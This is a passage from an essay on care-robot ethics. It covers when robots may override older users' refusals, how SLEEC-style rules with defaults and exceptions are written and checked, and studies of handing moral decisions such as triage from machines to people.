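Old age alone is not evidence of impaired capacity. Sorell and Draper point out that younger people can also be forgetful or have trouble moving, yet we let them run their own lives and make their own mistakes. They would normally put personal autonomy above safety in a robot's design, unless the likely harm is major. If a woman would rather risk a week of bruises than use a walking frame, the robot should let her, and she should be able to switch off its reminders about the frame. They accept that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, but they want a high threshold for major harm because otherwise a frail person would have few decisions left.

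In *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, Liedo (2024) takes a stricter view, arguing that a home-care robot should never act paternalistically towards a competent adult without human supervision. Her example is ROB-IN, a Spanish project to build a robot for older people who live independently. She accepts some paternalism. A parent may make a child wear a cycle helmet, and it may be legitimate for a relative to try to stop a woman with a health problem from salting her food.

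One of her reasons comes from the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho, who argues that paternalism is permissible only within the right kind of relationship. A parent may forbid a child to eat more sweets, for example, but a stranger may not. A robot can't have such a relationship with anyone, so it may not take a person's salt away even if it is right about their blood pressure.

This argument works well for hiding salt but less well for emergencies. A stranger may pull someone out of the path of a lorry, so a relationship can't always be necessary. It is also unclear who is being paternalistic when a daughter tells the robot to hide her mother's salt. If the robot is only the daughter's tool, the relationship that matters is between mother and daughter, and the question is whether the daughter may hide the salt.

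Liedo thinks people develop personal autonomy with the support of others, so not every interference with someone's wishes violates it. In her view, a robot may take part in paternalistic decisions that humans make, as long as those decisions meet the ethical standards for human paternalism. For example, the robot could tell the woman how salty her meals have been and, with her permission, share this with her doctor, who might try to change her mind.

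Liedo also argues that the user will have relatives and health workers around her, so there is no need to leave such conflicts to a robot. That is true of a dispute over salt, but at three in the morning the user may be alone. Liedo doesn't specify how much human participation is enough. A daughter who once ticked a box marked "lock the door after ten" has taken part in the decision, but without considering what her mother wants on a particular night.

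### Mistakes and the spread of control

A robot that may override people who lack capacity will also override some who have it. Its mistakes could outnumber its correct overrides, just as false alarms can outnumber real ones. If 5% of refusals come from people who can't understand what they are refusing, and the robot classifies 90% of refusals correctly in both groups, about two-thirds of its overrides will be mistakes. (The numbers are invented, and 90% is probably generous, since even a clinician may need a long conversation to assess capacity.)

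A robot that begins by preventing accidents may also end up controlling daily life. It might first cut the power to a forgotten hob, then stop a woman from climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard because a fall could break her hip, and then take away her biscuits because obesity is also dangerous. Each intervention can be justified as a small restriction that prevents a larger harm. As *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* points out, a straitjacket in a padded room would keep almost anyone physically safe, so the pursuit of safety has no natural stopping point. A robot can also enforce such restrictions all day, which no human carer has time to do.

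Cutting the power to the hob may still be right. A rule that covers only grave, irreversible and imminent harm would not apply to the biscuits. But somebody has to keep the rule that narrow, and a worried relative with access to the settings might add a restriction after every scare. Liedo warns that well-meaning people often assume all old people need protecting.

### Three refusals

#### A competent adult declines an ambulance

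For example, a woman has fallen in her kitchen. Her hip hurts, but she answers clearly and says she doesn't want an ambulance. One reason for the robot to call one anyway is that she may have an injury she can't feel. Another is that she could still send the crew away, so the call would interfere with her choice less than forced treatment would. But it would still bring strangers to her door after she has said no, and if the robot does this once, she may hide her next fall from it.

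Sorell and Draper suggest that a competent user may be the right person to decide what counts as an emergency, so a fall she feels able to cope with need not be one. But they also say that a robot should sometimes report a fall to a carer or a medical service against the user's wishes. Their high threshold for major harm suggests that the robot should do this only when a fall threatens serious injury.

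Researchers on the ACCOMPANY project presented a similar conflict to focus groups of older people and carers in France, the Netherlands and the UK. In one scenario, a man called Louis doesn't want the robot to alert anyone to his falls. Across the scenarios, the 123 participants favoured compromise, persuasion and negotiation. In *Care Monitoring and Companionship*, Jenkins and Draper (2015) also use the project's discussions to examine the tensions monitoring can create between an older person, her relatives and her professional carers. These discussions are useful evidence of what people consider fair, but the participants weren't dealing with an injured person who might be getting worse.

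In the kitchen, the robot could explain its concern once, offer to ring a neighbour instead, and accept her answer. It could also say that it will check on her in ten minutes and ring for help if she doesn't reply. If she then slurs her words or stops answering, the robot should call. Her earlier refusal was about a sore hip, and she made it while thinking clearly, so the robot can't infer from it what she would want if she were losing consciousness.

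#### A person with dementia leaves at night

The case for overriding a person is much stronger when a man with dementia puts on his coat and opens the front door at two in the morning in January. He may not understand how cold it is, and he could die if he gets lost. But his diagnosis alone isn't enough to justify stopping him, because he may be stepping outside to smoke, as he has done every night for forty years.

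Orpwood and colleagues (2008) designed a smart home for a man with dementia that intervened in stages. If he went near the door at night, it played a recording of his daughter's voice encouraging him to go back to bed. If he went out anyway, it alerted care staff in the building. It also turned off the cooker and taps if he left them on, but he could turn them back on. The designers built the system for one man after studying his habits and consulting his daughter and carers, so it shows that the approach is possible but doesn't establish that it would work for everyone.

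A robot could do the same, and could also follow him and keep the carer informed of where he is. Telling the carer reduces his privacy but may prevent hypothermia. Locking him in restricts him far more and could kill him in a fire. It would be easiest to defend locking the door if a carer had assessed the danger that night and needed five minutes to reach him, but locking it every evening would be imprisonment.

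Liedo's rule doesn't resolve this case, because it covers only competent users. She says someone who loses capacity is no longer a suitable user of a robot like ROB-IN. But dementia develops gradually, and the robot will often already be in the house when nobody is sure how much the man still understands. Somebody besides the robot has to review the arrangement as his condition changes.

#### A resident skips a pill

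A care home resident doesn't want her vitamin tablet. Nothing serious will happen if she misses it, and she can take one tomorrow, so neither argument for overriding her applies. The robot can remind her once in case she has forgotten, and then should leave her alone, as it should after an ordinary refusal of therapy. Sorell and Draper would have a medication sensor alert the user rather than a remote carer, and let the user decide whether to take the tablet.

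Refusing medicine is the case closest to the Finnish experiments, in which a robot that forced unnecessary medicine on a patient received the worst ratings. The experiments don't show whether people would mind if the robot told a nurse. If a patient has refused all her tablets for a week, staff may have good reason to know, because she may be having trouble swallowing. The robot could tell her that it will mention this to the nurse, who can then ask her about it. Medicines that are dangerous to miss need separate rules.

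### Agreeing in advance

Some of these conflicts are easier to resolve if the person has already decided what the robot should do. A woman who is prone to blackouts might tell it, "If I fall and hit my head, ring my daughter, even if I tell you not to." If the robot then rings despite her objections, it is still following a decision she made calmly and with more time to think. The man with dementia could have chosen the recording of his daughter's voice while he still understood what it was for. Participants in the ACCOMPANY focus groups thought that agreements made before a robot arrives could help settle later disputes.

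Sorell and Draper suggest that such agreements could cover robots that help people recover. Physiotherapists often coax or press patients into uncomfortable exercises, and a user might agree in advance to let a robot do the same. The robot might also refuse to do things that she could reasonably do for herself. But they see a difficulty if she later stops cooperating. A funder can take back an unused exercise machine without much loss to her, but taking back a robot with many functions would also deprive her of its other help, so a user who relies on it to fetch and carry might agree to almost anything to keep it.

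Her family can apply similar pressure. If her son says that she must accept a camera and automatic alerts or move into a care home, her signature shows only that she prefers them to moving. Someone should go through the terms with her privately, and she should be able to reject the alerts but keep the robot.

Even an agreement made freely may not fit the situation that arises. Someone who agreed that the robot should report any fall may have imagined lying unconscious on the stairs, not sitting on the carpet with a bruised elbow. The agreement should therefore specify the circumstances as well as the action, and the robot should remind the person of it from time to time so that they can change it.

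The decision is harder when she changes her mind during an emergency. If she still has capacity, her present refusal should normally count for more than her earlier consent. But the agreement was meant for occasions when her judgement might fail, so the robot first has to decide whether this is one of them, and robots are bad at that. She can avoid part of the problem by choosing a trigger that a robot can detect, such as giving the wrong answer twice when it asks what day it is. This is a crude test, because many retired people lose track of the day even when their judgement is sound. It would be safer for the robot to respond by calling someone she has chosen than by locking a door.

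Advance consent can't help a person who has already lost the capacity to give it. A relative can decide for him, but that is not his own consent. And a man who agreed years ago to let the robot keep him indoors at night may since have come to love walking in the garden after dark. He no longer remembers the agreement or the fears behind it. If the garden is safe, enforcing the agreement would be cruel.

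## How can rules for intervening be written into a robot?

A woman may arrange in advance for her robot to ring her daughter whenever she falls and hits her head, even if she objects at the time. To do this, the robot needs a rule that defines a fall, sets a time limit for ringing and lists anything that should change its response. Engineers often write such rules as a default action followed by exceptions.

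### Defaults and defeaters

A defeater is an exception that cancels or replaces what a rule would otherwise require. A rule with one defeater has this form:

> when *trigger*, then *action* within *time limit*, unless *condition*, in which case *other action*

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives example rules for a home robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes, with no exceptions. When it is mealtime, the robot must tell the user within ten minutes, or remind her later if she is busy.

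If the designer leaves out the other action, a true condition switches the rule off. If more than one of a rule's defeaters is true, the last true one takes precedence. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) also describes an "otherwise" clause for a fallback, as in "ring the daughter within one minute, otherwise ring the neighbour".

### A rule for someone who has fallen

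In the first version of their rule for falls, Calinescu and colleagues have the robot call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor. If the person doesn't assent, the robot must not call during those four minutes. This exception seems meant to respect refusals, but it also covers unconscious people, who can't assent, so the robot would never have to call for them. The corrected rule applies the exception only if the person is responsive and doesn't assent. The robot can check whether they are responsive by asking "Are you okay?", so the designer still has to decide how long it waits for a response and what counts as one.

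The first version also conflicts with the rule about smoke. If a woman refuses help and the smoke alarm sounds within the next two minutes, the robot must call before the four-minute ban on calling ends. Calinescu and colleagues remove the contradiction by shortening the ban to one minute, but the robot might still wait up to a minute to report a fire because she had refused help with a fall. The shorter ban also protects her from an unwanted call for only one minute.

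It would be better to make the smoke alarm a defeater. The following rule does this and adds the later checks suggested for a competent adult who declines an ambulance:

```
WHEN    a person is on the floor after a fall
THEN    call the emergency services within 4 minutes
UNLESS  she is responsive and refuses the call
        THEN do not call, and check on her every 10 minutes
UNLESS  she stops responding or becomes confused,
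        or the smoke alarm is sounding
        THEN call at once
```

| What happens | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| She never responds | Calls within four minutes |
| She accepts help | Calls within four minutes |
| She clearly refuses | Doesn't call, and checks again in ten minutes |
| She refuses but is confused ten minutes later | Calls at once |
| She refuses and the smoke alarm sounds | Calls at once |

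The last defeater overrides her refusal, so it needs an ethical justification as well as correct grammar.

### How people supply the rules

Calinescu and colleagues' rules are called SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they are meant to express. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous‑Agent Rules* (2022), Townsend, Paterson and colleagues developed a process for turning broad principles into such rules.

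Calinescu and colleagues suggest using it within a longer process. The process begins with a list of what the robot can do, because a camera raises privacy questions that a thermometer doesn't. A group that may include ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users then chooses the principles that matter. For each principle, the group looks for something the robot can detect or do that can stand in for it. For example, the robot can use speech recognition to detect spoken assent, which can stand in for personal autonomy. The group then writes a rule about when the robot needs assent and looks for exceptions to it.

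Writing a rule can show that the robot lacks an ability it needs. For example, the corrected fall rule won't work on a robot that can't tell whether someone is responsive. If the developers can't add that ability, Calinescu and colleagues think they should cancel the robot, and regard this as a good outcome because it prevents a harmful product.

### Finding faults before use

People from different professions can easily write rules that don't fit together. Software can translate the rules into logic and search for four kinds of fault:

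- Two rules conflict if the robot can't always obey both, as with the fall and the smoke alarm.
- A rule is redundant if obeying another rule always satisfies it. A rule to report smoke within five minutes adds nothing to one that requires a call within two.
- A set of rules is insufficient if it permits something that the group wanted to prevent.
- A set is too restrictive if it blocks something the robot is for, such as getting help for an unconscious person.

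Calinescu and colleagues describe one tool that compares rules in pairs and another that examines the whole set. A further check compares the rules with a model of the robot's design. In their example, engineers have accidentally designed the robot to finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The software finds a sequence of events in which someone falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot calls for help after five minutes instead of four.

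These checks can't show that the group chose good rules. A robot that ignored every fall would pass if nobody had listed falls as a concern. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates such rules into formal logic, therefore still calls an ethical review of the whole system essential.

### When a patient refuses her medicine

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, apply this approach to a care robot whose user refuses her medicine. Leaving her alone respects her autonomy, but she may come to harm without the medicine.

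A decision ladder is a diagram that breaks a decision into steps, such as deciding what a robot should do when a user refuses her medicine. On the way up the left side, a timer goes off, the robot tells the user her medicine is due, she refuses, and the robot works out whether the medicine is critical. At the top, someone predicts the consequences of each option and decides which goal has priority. On the way down the right side, the robot turns that decision into tasks and carries them out.

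The robot handles the lower steps of the ladder, where it can react to a signal or follow a rule. People make the judgement at the top in advance and write it into the rules, so nobody needs to deliberate at the bedside. A ladder normally has one right-hand side, but Townsend and colleagues draw two, one for preventing harm and one for respecting personal autonomy. They then draw four to allow for urgency and repeated refusals.

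They write each rule in ordinary English and then in a formal language that a robot can process. The two versions don't always match:

| Medicine she refuses | Rule in English | Formal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, high urgency, such as an inhaler | Administer it and call support immediately | Do both within one minute |
| Critical, medium urgency | Wait two hours, then do both | Do both within one minute |
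| Critical, low urgency | Wait two hours, then do both | Do both within two hours |
| Not critical, such as a vitamin | Don't administer it, and count the refusal | Count the refusal |
| Not critical, tenth refusal in a row | Call support and restart the count | Call support and restart the count |

A patient refusing a critical medicine of medium urgency would have two hours under the rule written in English and one minute under the formal rule. For low urgency, the formal rule sets a deadline instead of a waiting period, so the robot could act immediately. The formal rule also doesn't forbid the robot from giving the patient the vitamin. A search for conflicts might not find these differences, because each version can be consistent by itself, so someone has to compare the two.

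Urgency changes how long the robot waits but not what it eventually does. If the medicine is critical, the patient's refusal delays the robot by two hours at most, whether she is confused or thinking clearly. Townsend and colleagues also combine administering the medicine and calling support into one action, without specifying how a robot would administer medicine to someone who is refusing it. Separating the two steps would be safer. The robot could offer the medicine again and call a nurse, who could use the two hours to find out why the patient doesn't want it.

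The paper is a worked example and leaves consulting stakeholders for later. It includes patients among the people to consult in one place, but elsewhere lists only doctors, nurses and carers as stakeholders. Leaving patients out would probably change the rules. In Korchut and colleagues' survey, for example, clinical staff were much keener than potential users on having a robot check that medicine is taken correctly.

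### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a separate program that applies SLEEC rules while a robot works. Its monitor turns sensor readings into conditions. For example, a temperature of 26 degrees or more becomes "the room is too warm". The enforcer checks these conditions against the rules and selects any action the rules require. The executor breaks that action into tasks and passes them to the robot's control software, where they override tasks already planned. Because the rules are separate from the rest of the software, an expert can change them without reprogramming the robot.

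Their scenario is a rehabilitation centre where a humanoid robot helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends the robot data such as heart rate and glucose trends. Nine rules cover matters such as privacy, sleep and requests for food. One of them applies when a patient is not exercising during a training session:

- By default, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest.
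- If she did fewer repetitions than expected, it encourages her.
- If it has already encouraged her, it asks on its screen how she wants to continue.
- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The order matters more here than in Calinescu and colleagues' notation, because a later exception applies only if all the earlier ones are also true. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot could tell a lack of motivation from a physical problem before interrupting the session. But suppose a woman finishes all her repetitions and then feels a sharp pain in her knee. Because she hasn't done too few repetitions, the robot shows her the next exercise by default. In Calinescu and colleagues' notation, the last true exception decides, so the robot would alert the nurse.

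The researchers tested the program with 750 randomly generated combinations of conditions, and it selected the expected action every time. It added a delay of 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, which is very short compared with the timing errors in Yang, Liang and colleagues' robot tests. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it stayed below 300 milliseconds for sets of around 300 clauses, far more than the nine rules contain.

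These are good results for software that has to follow rules, but they don't show that the rules protect patients. The researchers derived the expected actions from the rules, so showing another exercise to the woman with the painful knee would count as a success. They also simulated the sensor conditions, partly to keep errors in the robot's perception out of the test. They demonstrated only the training rule on a real humanoid robot, and that prototype doesn't yet implement time limits.

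### Severe problems outside the rules

De Sanctis and colleagues leave severe physical problems to the robot's "default mission logic", the basic program that runs its normal work. If a patient collapses, the robot should respond without first checking whether it has encouraged her enough. A basic emergency response could also keep working if the separate rule program failed. The robot can already alert staff to abnormal smartwatch readings.

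But the rule program can interfere with that response. Suppose the basic program is preparing to call a nurse when the rules require the robot to encourage the patient. If tasks from the rules override tasks the robot has already planned, the robot could encourage the patient instead of calling the nurse. The designers would need to give emergency responses priority and test both programs together, because checking the nine rules against each other can't reveal a conflict with the basic program.

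Moving emergencies into the basic program also hides some of the choices that people most need to discuss. A robot needs no ethical rule to detect a collapse, but whether it should call an ambulance after the patient has refused one is partly a question of values. Calinescu and colleagues put that choice in a rule that a patient or nurse can read and object to. The basic program could detect the collapse and stop the exercise immediately, while a readable rule determines whom the robot calls and how it responds to a refusal.

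### A robot that learned from ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, taught a computer a general principle for guiding a small robot that reminds people to take medicine. They used ethicists' judgements about particular cases instead of writing a rule for each situation. The principle determines how often the robot reminds a patient and when it notifies an overseer, such as a doctor, according to UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot*.

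The robot weighs three duties: minimising harm, maximising good and respecting the patient's autonomy (*Will your family robot share your family's values*, Great Bend Tribune). Each is a prima facie duty, meaning it holds unless another duty outweighs it. Every possible action gets a score for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. In one situation from a later version with seven duties, warning the patient scored −1 for respecting her autonomy and notifying an overseer scored −2.

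The website Machine Ethics divides the Andersons' method into four steps. The Andersons collect cases in which people generally agree about the right action, identify the features and duties that matter, derive a principle that balances the duties, and put that principle into a machine. A computer can learn the principle by comparing the scores of two actions in each case and looking for thresholds that reproduce the ethicists' answers.

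As an invented example, suppose the ethicists agree that the robot should notify a doctor if this improves the harm score by at least 1, even though it counts against the patient's autonomy. They also agree that the robot should accept a refusal if notifying would make no difference to harm. After a missed dose of one medicine, the harm score for leaving the patient alone falls steadily from 0 to −2 over four hours. If notifying the doctor would prevent that harm, the robot should do so after two hours. If the patient refuses a vitamin that is harmless to miss, the robot should accept the refusal.

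The real robot's scores change over time in a similar way. According to the blog post *machine ethics in scientific american* (2010), the robot receives information about the medicine, including how long it takes to lose the benefit. It reminds the patient when its principle makes a reminder preferable to silence. It notifies the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit by not taking the medicine.

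This is more flexible than applying the same two-hour limit to every less urgent critical medicine. The robot only reminds and notifies, so a patient can still refuse to take the medicine. But its timing is only as accurate as the information about the medicine, and a wrong estimate could delay the notification by hours. In Scientific American, the Andersons call their robot a first demonstration. It shows that the method can work in a machine, but not that patients fare better with it.

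### Cases that nobody foresaw

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that people will find every defeater. For example, they might overlook that a patient can refuse a tablet because she has already taken it. A robot following the rule for a critical medicine would then give her a double dose.

De Sanctis and colleagues' program classifies the robot's situation as respecting ethical principles when no rule applies, on the assumption that the rules are complete. If they are not, a danger that nobody foresaw may trigger no rule, and the program would then wrongly classify the situation as respecting those principles. Having the robot ask a person by default in unusual situations would help, provided that it recognises them as unusual and has time to ask.

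A learned principle can cover unfamiliar combinations of harm, benefit and autonomy without a new rule for each, but it can't weigh a duty that nobody included. A patient might refuse her medication in front of a visitor because she doesn't want him to know she is ill. A robot that weighs only those three duties has no separate score for her privacy, so it might remind her again while he can hear. Milli and colleagues' simulated robots had a similar problem when their models of people lacked relevant features.

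### Triggers that are hard to define

Some conditions in these rules sound clear but are hard for a robot to detect. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) discusses a robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. The robot should refuse if the user is undressed, unless she is "highly distressed". The paper replaces this phrase with a score from 0 to 1, based on her age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature.

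The robot measures how strongly these readings match patterns for low, medium and high distress. If *L*, *M* and *H* are the total weights of the matching patterns, then

distress = (0.2*L* + 0.5*M* + 0.8*H*) / (*L* + *M* + *H*)

The robot opens the curtains if the score is above 0.6. In Assadi and Inverardi's example, the score is 0.635, which they interpret as high distress. But if no low-distress pattern matches, the formula gives 0.635 when medium distress has 55% of the weight and high distress only 45%. The cut-off therefore depends on how much evidence the designer thinks is enough, and another designer could reasonably choose 0.65 or 0.7.

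The paper works through the method without testing it on people. A test would have to include people whose readings are high for reasons other than distress, since a fever raises body temperature and climbing stairs raises heart rate. The score makes the robot's decisions consistent, but the robot can still repeatedly mistake a woman who is hot and out of breath for one in distress.

The Andersons' principle has vague parts too. Somebody has to decide when a loss of benefit is "considerable" and turn that judgement into a number. The ethicists may agree on how to score a missed vitamin and a missed day of insulin, but disagree on a missed tablet that would leave a woman with a painful but harmless night.

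### When the people consulted disagree

Four experts who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed De Sanctis and colleagues' rules. They disagreed about why a robot should withhold a patient's data if she hasn't consented to sharing it. Two thought this preserved her autonomy, but another considered it a legal requirement. De Sanctis's team adopted the legal interpretation. The robot's behaviour was the same either way, but the reason could matter if, for instance, the law changed and the patient still objected.

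Other disagreements would change what the robot does. A nurse may want it to report every refused tablet, while the patient wants it to tell nobody. Software can show them that their rules conflict, but it can't determine which one the robot should follow. Calinescu and colleagues recognise that the people consulted may never reach a consensus, and call for better ways to negotiate and to decide when negotiation should stop.

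The Andersons avoid much of this difficulty by learning from cases in which people already agree. This gives the robot a sound starting point, but it has to extrapolate to contested cases, such as a competent woman who refuses a medicine she needs. The people who agree are also ethicists, and patients may not share their view. Before using the learned principle, researchers could give the same cases to a separate group of patients and record where their answers differ from the ethicists'. For those cases, the robot could offer each patient a choice in advance, such as whether to notify a doctor after one missed dose or three.

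## Which urgent decisions should stay with people, and who answers for the outcome?

People who disagree about a missed tablet can discuss it before anyone writes a rule, but an emergency can raise the same kind of disagreement when there is no time for discussion. Suppose two residents of a care home fall at the same time at opposite ends of a corridor, and the robot has to send the only night nurse to one of them first.

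Stopping a child at the kerb is as urgent as choosing which of two patients to treat first, but almost everyone wants the child kept safe. If the robot gets it wrong, it has made a mistake about the facts: no car was coming, or the child was going to stop anyway. With the two patients, people could know all the facts and still disagree about whom to treat first. Some would choose the worse injured, others the one more likely to survive, the younger one, or whoever arrived first. Each rule puts one person's claim above another's, and better sensors can't show which rule is right. Several Karlsruhe visitors rejected a robot's decision in the hospital dilemma for this kind of reason, even though both patients needed care urgently.

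Some choices between people are easy to agree on. Nearly everyone would send the nurse to a resident who has stopped breathing rather than one with a bruised knee. A useful test is whether people would still disagree given all the information and plenty of time.

### Sharing decisions at a simulated fire

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) tested a robot that makes the easier moral decisions itself and passes the harder ones to a person. Their 72 participants, at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, played a computer game based on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's work with a firefighting robot. Each participant worked with two simulated robots in turn to find and rescue victims in a burning building of 14 offices. The decisions included whether to put out a fire before moving a mildly hurt victim, and whether to send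 firefighters in for a critically hurt one.

The robots calculated how morally sensitive each decision was. The researchers had asked expert firefighters which features of a fire mattered, then had 54 people rate situations that combined those features. From the ratings they derived a formula for each type of decision. For sending in firefighters to rescue a victim, it was

moral sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*T* − 0.48*D*

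Here *R* is the number of minutes before the building may collapse, *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold, and *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. *T* and *D* are otherwise 0. The less autonomous robot passed a decision to the participant when the score was above 3.5, and the more autonomous robot did so only above 5. On average, people in the earlier survey became uncomfortable with letting a machine decide at a score of about 4.2. Participants could take a decision back from either robot or return one to it.

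In a hot building with the victim far from the source, the score is 4.47 when 40 minutes are left, so only the less autonomous robot hands the decision over. At 20 minutes the score is 5.47, and both robots do. Having less time makes these robots more likely to defer, contrary to the common claim about emergencies, probably because a building close to collapse endangers the firefighters as well as the victim. Handing over is feasible because the participant is already watching and 20 minutes in the game last two real minutes, which is more time than a parent has when a child is running towards the road.

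The less autonomous robot left 71% of decisions to participants, and the more autonomous one left 19%. Participants trusted the less autonomous robot slightly more on moral matters (5.81 versus 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 7) and overrode a smaller share of its allocations. Their ratings of the two robots' competence did not differ reliably.

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer being more involved to having a more autonomous robot. The stated preferences support this less strongly than the trust ratings do, because only 38 participants noticed any difference between the robots. Of those, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference.

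The study also measured "meaningful human control", the idea that people should understand and direct a machine well enough to be morally responsible for what it does. The score was the lowest of five measures, such as awareness of the situation and understanding of the robot. It averaged 51% with the less autonomous robot and 47% with the more autonomous one. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. One measure counted how often participants failed to take over decisions scoring between 4.2 and 5, which only the more autonomous robot made on its own. A participant who never touched the controls would therefore have done perfectly on this measure with the less autonomous robot and badly with the more autonomous one.

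Participants could override the more autonomous robot, but when it kept a decision that scored 4.2 or higher, they took the decision back only 27% of the time. Some didn't intervene because they trusted the robot. If a decision should belong to a person, it is therefore safer to design the robot to hand it over than to let the robot keep it and rely on the person to object.

Some participants saw only a sensitivity score, such as 4.6, some also saw how much each feature had contributed to it, and some saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option, such as "The exit may collapse while I put out the fire." Consequences give a person more to act on than a score does, and participants who saw them took back more decisions, especially sensitive ones that the more autonomous robot had kept.

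Leaving more decisions to people also has a drawback. Participants' sense of control, which included how well they kept an overview and coped with time pressure, was more often their weakest measure with the less autonomous robot. But most participants rescued every victim with either robot, so the game doesn't show how many lives a slower human decision might lose. Nearly all the participants were under 35, and none of their mistakes could hurt anyone. Although the experiment is good evidence of how people share control in a game, it is much weaker evidence of how a nurse would share it while caring for two real patients.

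### When medics would hand over triage

DARPA, the American military's research agency, has studied the same problem with wounded people. It launched its In the Moment programme on the premise that experienced leaders may reasonably choose differently when no single answer is right (DARPA, 2022). Its researchers therefore try to copy the priorities of a particular trusted person.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. They first measured each person's triage priorities, such as how far a medic favours patients who weren't to blame for the incident, or patients from the medic's own unit. Then they showed each medic the decisions of several AI systems, some of which matched the medic's priorities more closely than others.

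Medics trusted a system more when its choices were closer to their own, though the link was weak (a correlation of about 0.23). When they had to choose between two systems, medics who delegated picked the one tuned to match a person's priorities over an untuned one 85% of the time. We can't tell from this how many would rather have kept the decision themselves.

People without medical training also trust a system more when it agrees with them. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, ran a pilot for the same programme with 263 civilians. When the AI made the same triage choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 87% greater. Explanations mattered most to participants who already agreed with the AI, so Smith and colleagues suggest that explanations reinforce trust rather than create it. Trust was lower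 when the AI gave no explanation, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

British military medics took part in similar trials in October 2025. They judged whether they would delegate to a "medic" whose priorities were like or unlike their own, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, described the trials in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* in March 2026, before any results. Hiding the AI separates the effect of shared priorities from any dislike of machines, but the answers may not predict whether medics would delegate to a system they knew was an AI.

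A medic's agreement with a machine is a poor reason to trust it when one answer is plainly wrong, because both can make the same mistake. Agreement is a better reason when values are contested, but only for the medic. A medic who puts soldiers from his own unit first might welcome a machine that does the same, but the wounded stranger who waits longer chose neither of them. The medic's willingness to delegate is evidence that he is comfortable handing over the decision, and patients need a separate reason to accept the result.

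### Waiting also has victims

Someone might object that requiring a human decision can kill people. If the robot isn't allowed to choose which patient to treat, both may die before a doctor arrives.

The length of the wait matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. A machine can treat two patients, one after the other. Each patient's chance of survival falls by two percentage points for every minute before the machine starts. Waiting ten minutes for a doctor to choose the order lowers each patient's chance by 20 points, an average loss of 0.4 lives between them. If the patients are otherwise alike, the doctor's choice changes who is more likely to live but doesn't make up for that loss. Tossing a coin at once would save more people on average. If a doctor can answer by video in thirty seconds, the loss is only 0.02 lives, and many people would accept that to have a human decide.

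Machines shouldn't always have to wait for a person, but it doesn't follow that they may judge which patient matters more. A machine can treat the nearest patient first, or pick one at random, without comparing the worth of patients' lives by age or character. Some patients will still lose out under such a rule, and someone should approve it beforehand.

A machine can often do something useful before the contested choice arises. The care-home robot can ring for a second nurse, switch on the lights and ask each resident whether they can speak. It can also collect facts that help a person decide faster. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes a system that assesses casualties from several kinds of sensor data. The system is intended to support expert responders, not replace their judgement, so it depends on a responder being available.

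It also matters whether anyone can reverse the first step. If the robot sends the nurse to the left and she finds only a bruise, she can turn round after losing a minute. Taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another may do harm that no one can undo, so the case for waiting is stronger there than when starting to treat someone.

### Setting the priorities beforehand

People could also avoid the delay by ranking the claims in advance and letting the machine apply the ranking. Medics already work partly like this when they follow triage protocols, which set out which signs to check and whom to treat first.

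Current AI systems can follow such instructions at least some of the time. *ALIGN* (2025) describes software that steers a language model towards a chosen value. In one example, a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured and need treatment. When the researchers told the model to give great weight to moral desert, it gave priority to the person who had tried to stop the thief, because that person had more "moral merit".

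The model in this example followed its instructions, but many doctors would say that a patient's moral record has no place in triage. The danger is that a machine can apply a bad priority as reliably as a good one, and far more often than a single prejudiced medic could. Written priorities do have one advantage over a doctor's unspoken ones, because patients and relatives can read them and object.

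If people set the ranking, the decision may still be theirs when no one is present. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) distinguishes machines that extend a person's will from machines onto which a person offloads it, and argues that a machine running without a supervisor can still extend a person's will and so remain under meaningful human control. The argument is philosophical and its main examples are military, but it is convincing for the cases that the person had in mind. If the manager of a care home rules that the robot should send the nurse to an unconscious resident first, the robot carries out the manager's decision when one resident is unconscious and the other is talking. If both are conscious, and one is choking while the other bleeds, the manager's rule doesn't cover the case and the robot makes the decision.

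*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* weighs how closely a machine shares a person's values against how accurate its beliefs are and which actions are open to it. It shows that trusting a machine with every kind of problem requires nearly perfect agreement on values and complete trust in its beliefs, which people rarely have. That is a reason for a care home to delegate narrowly. It can authorise a few rankings that staff, residents and families have discussed. For everything else, it can require the robot to fall back on a neutral rule such as "nearest first" while the robot keeps trying to reach a person.

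### Blame for acting and for holding back

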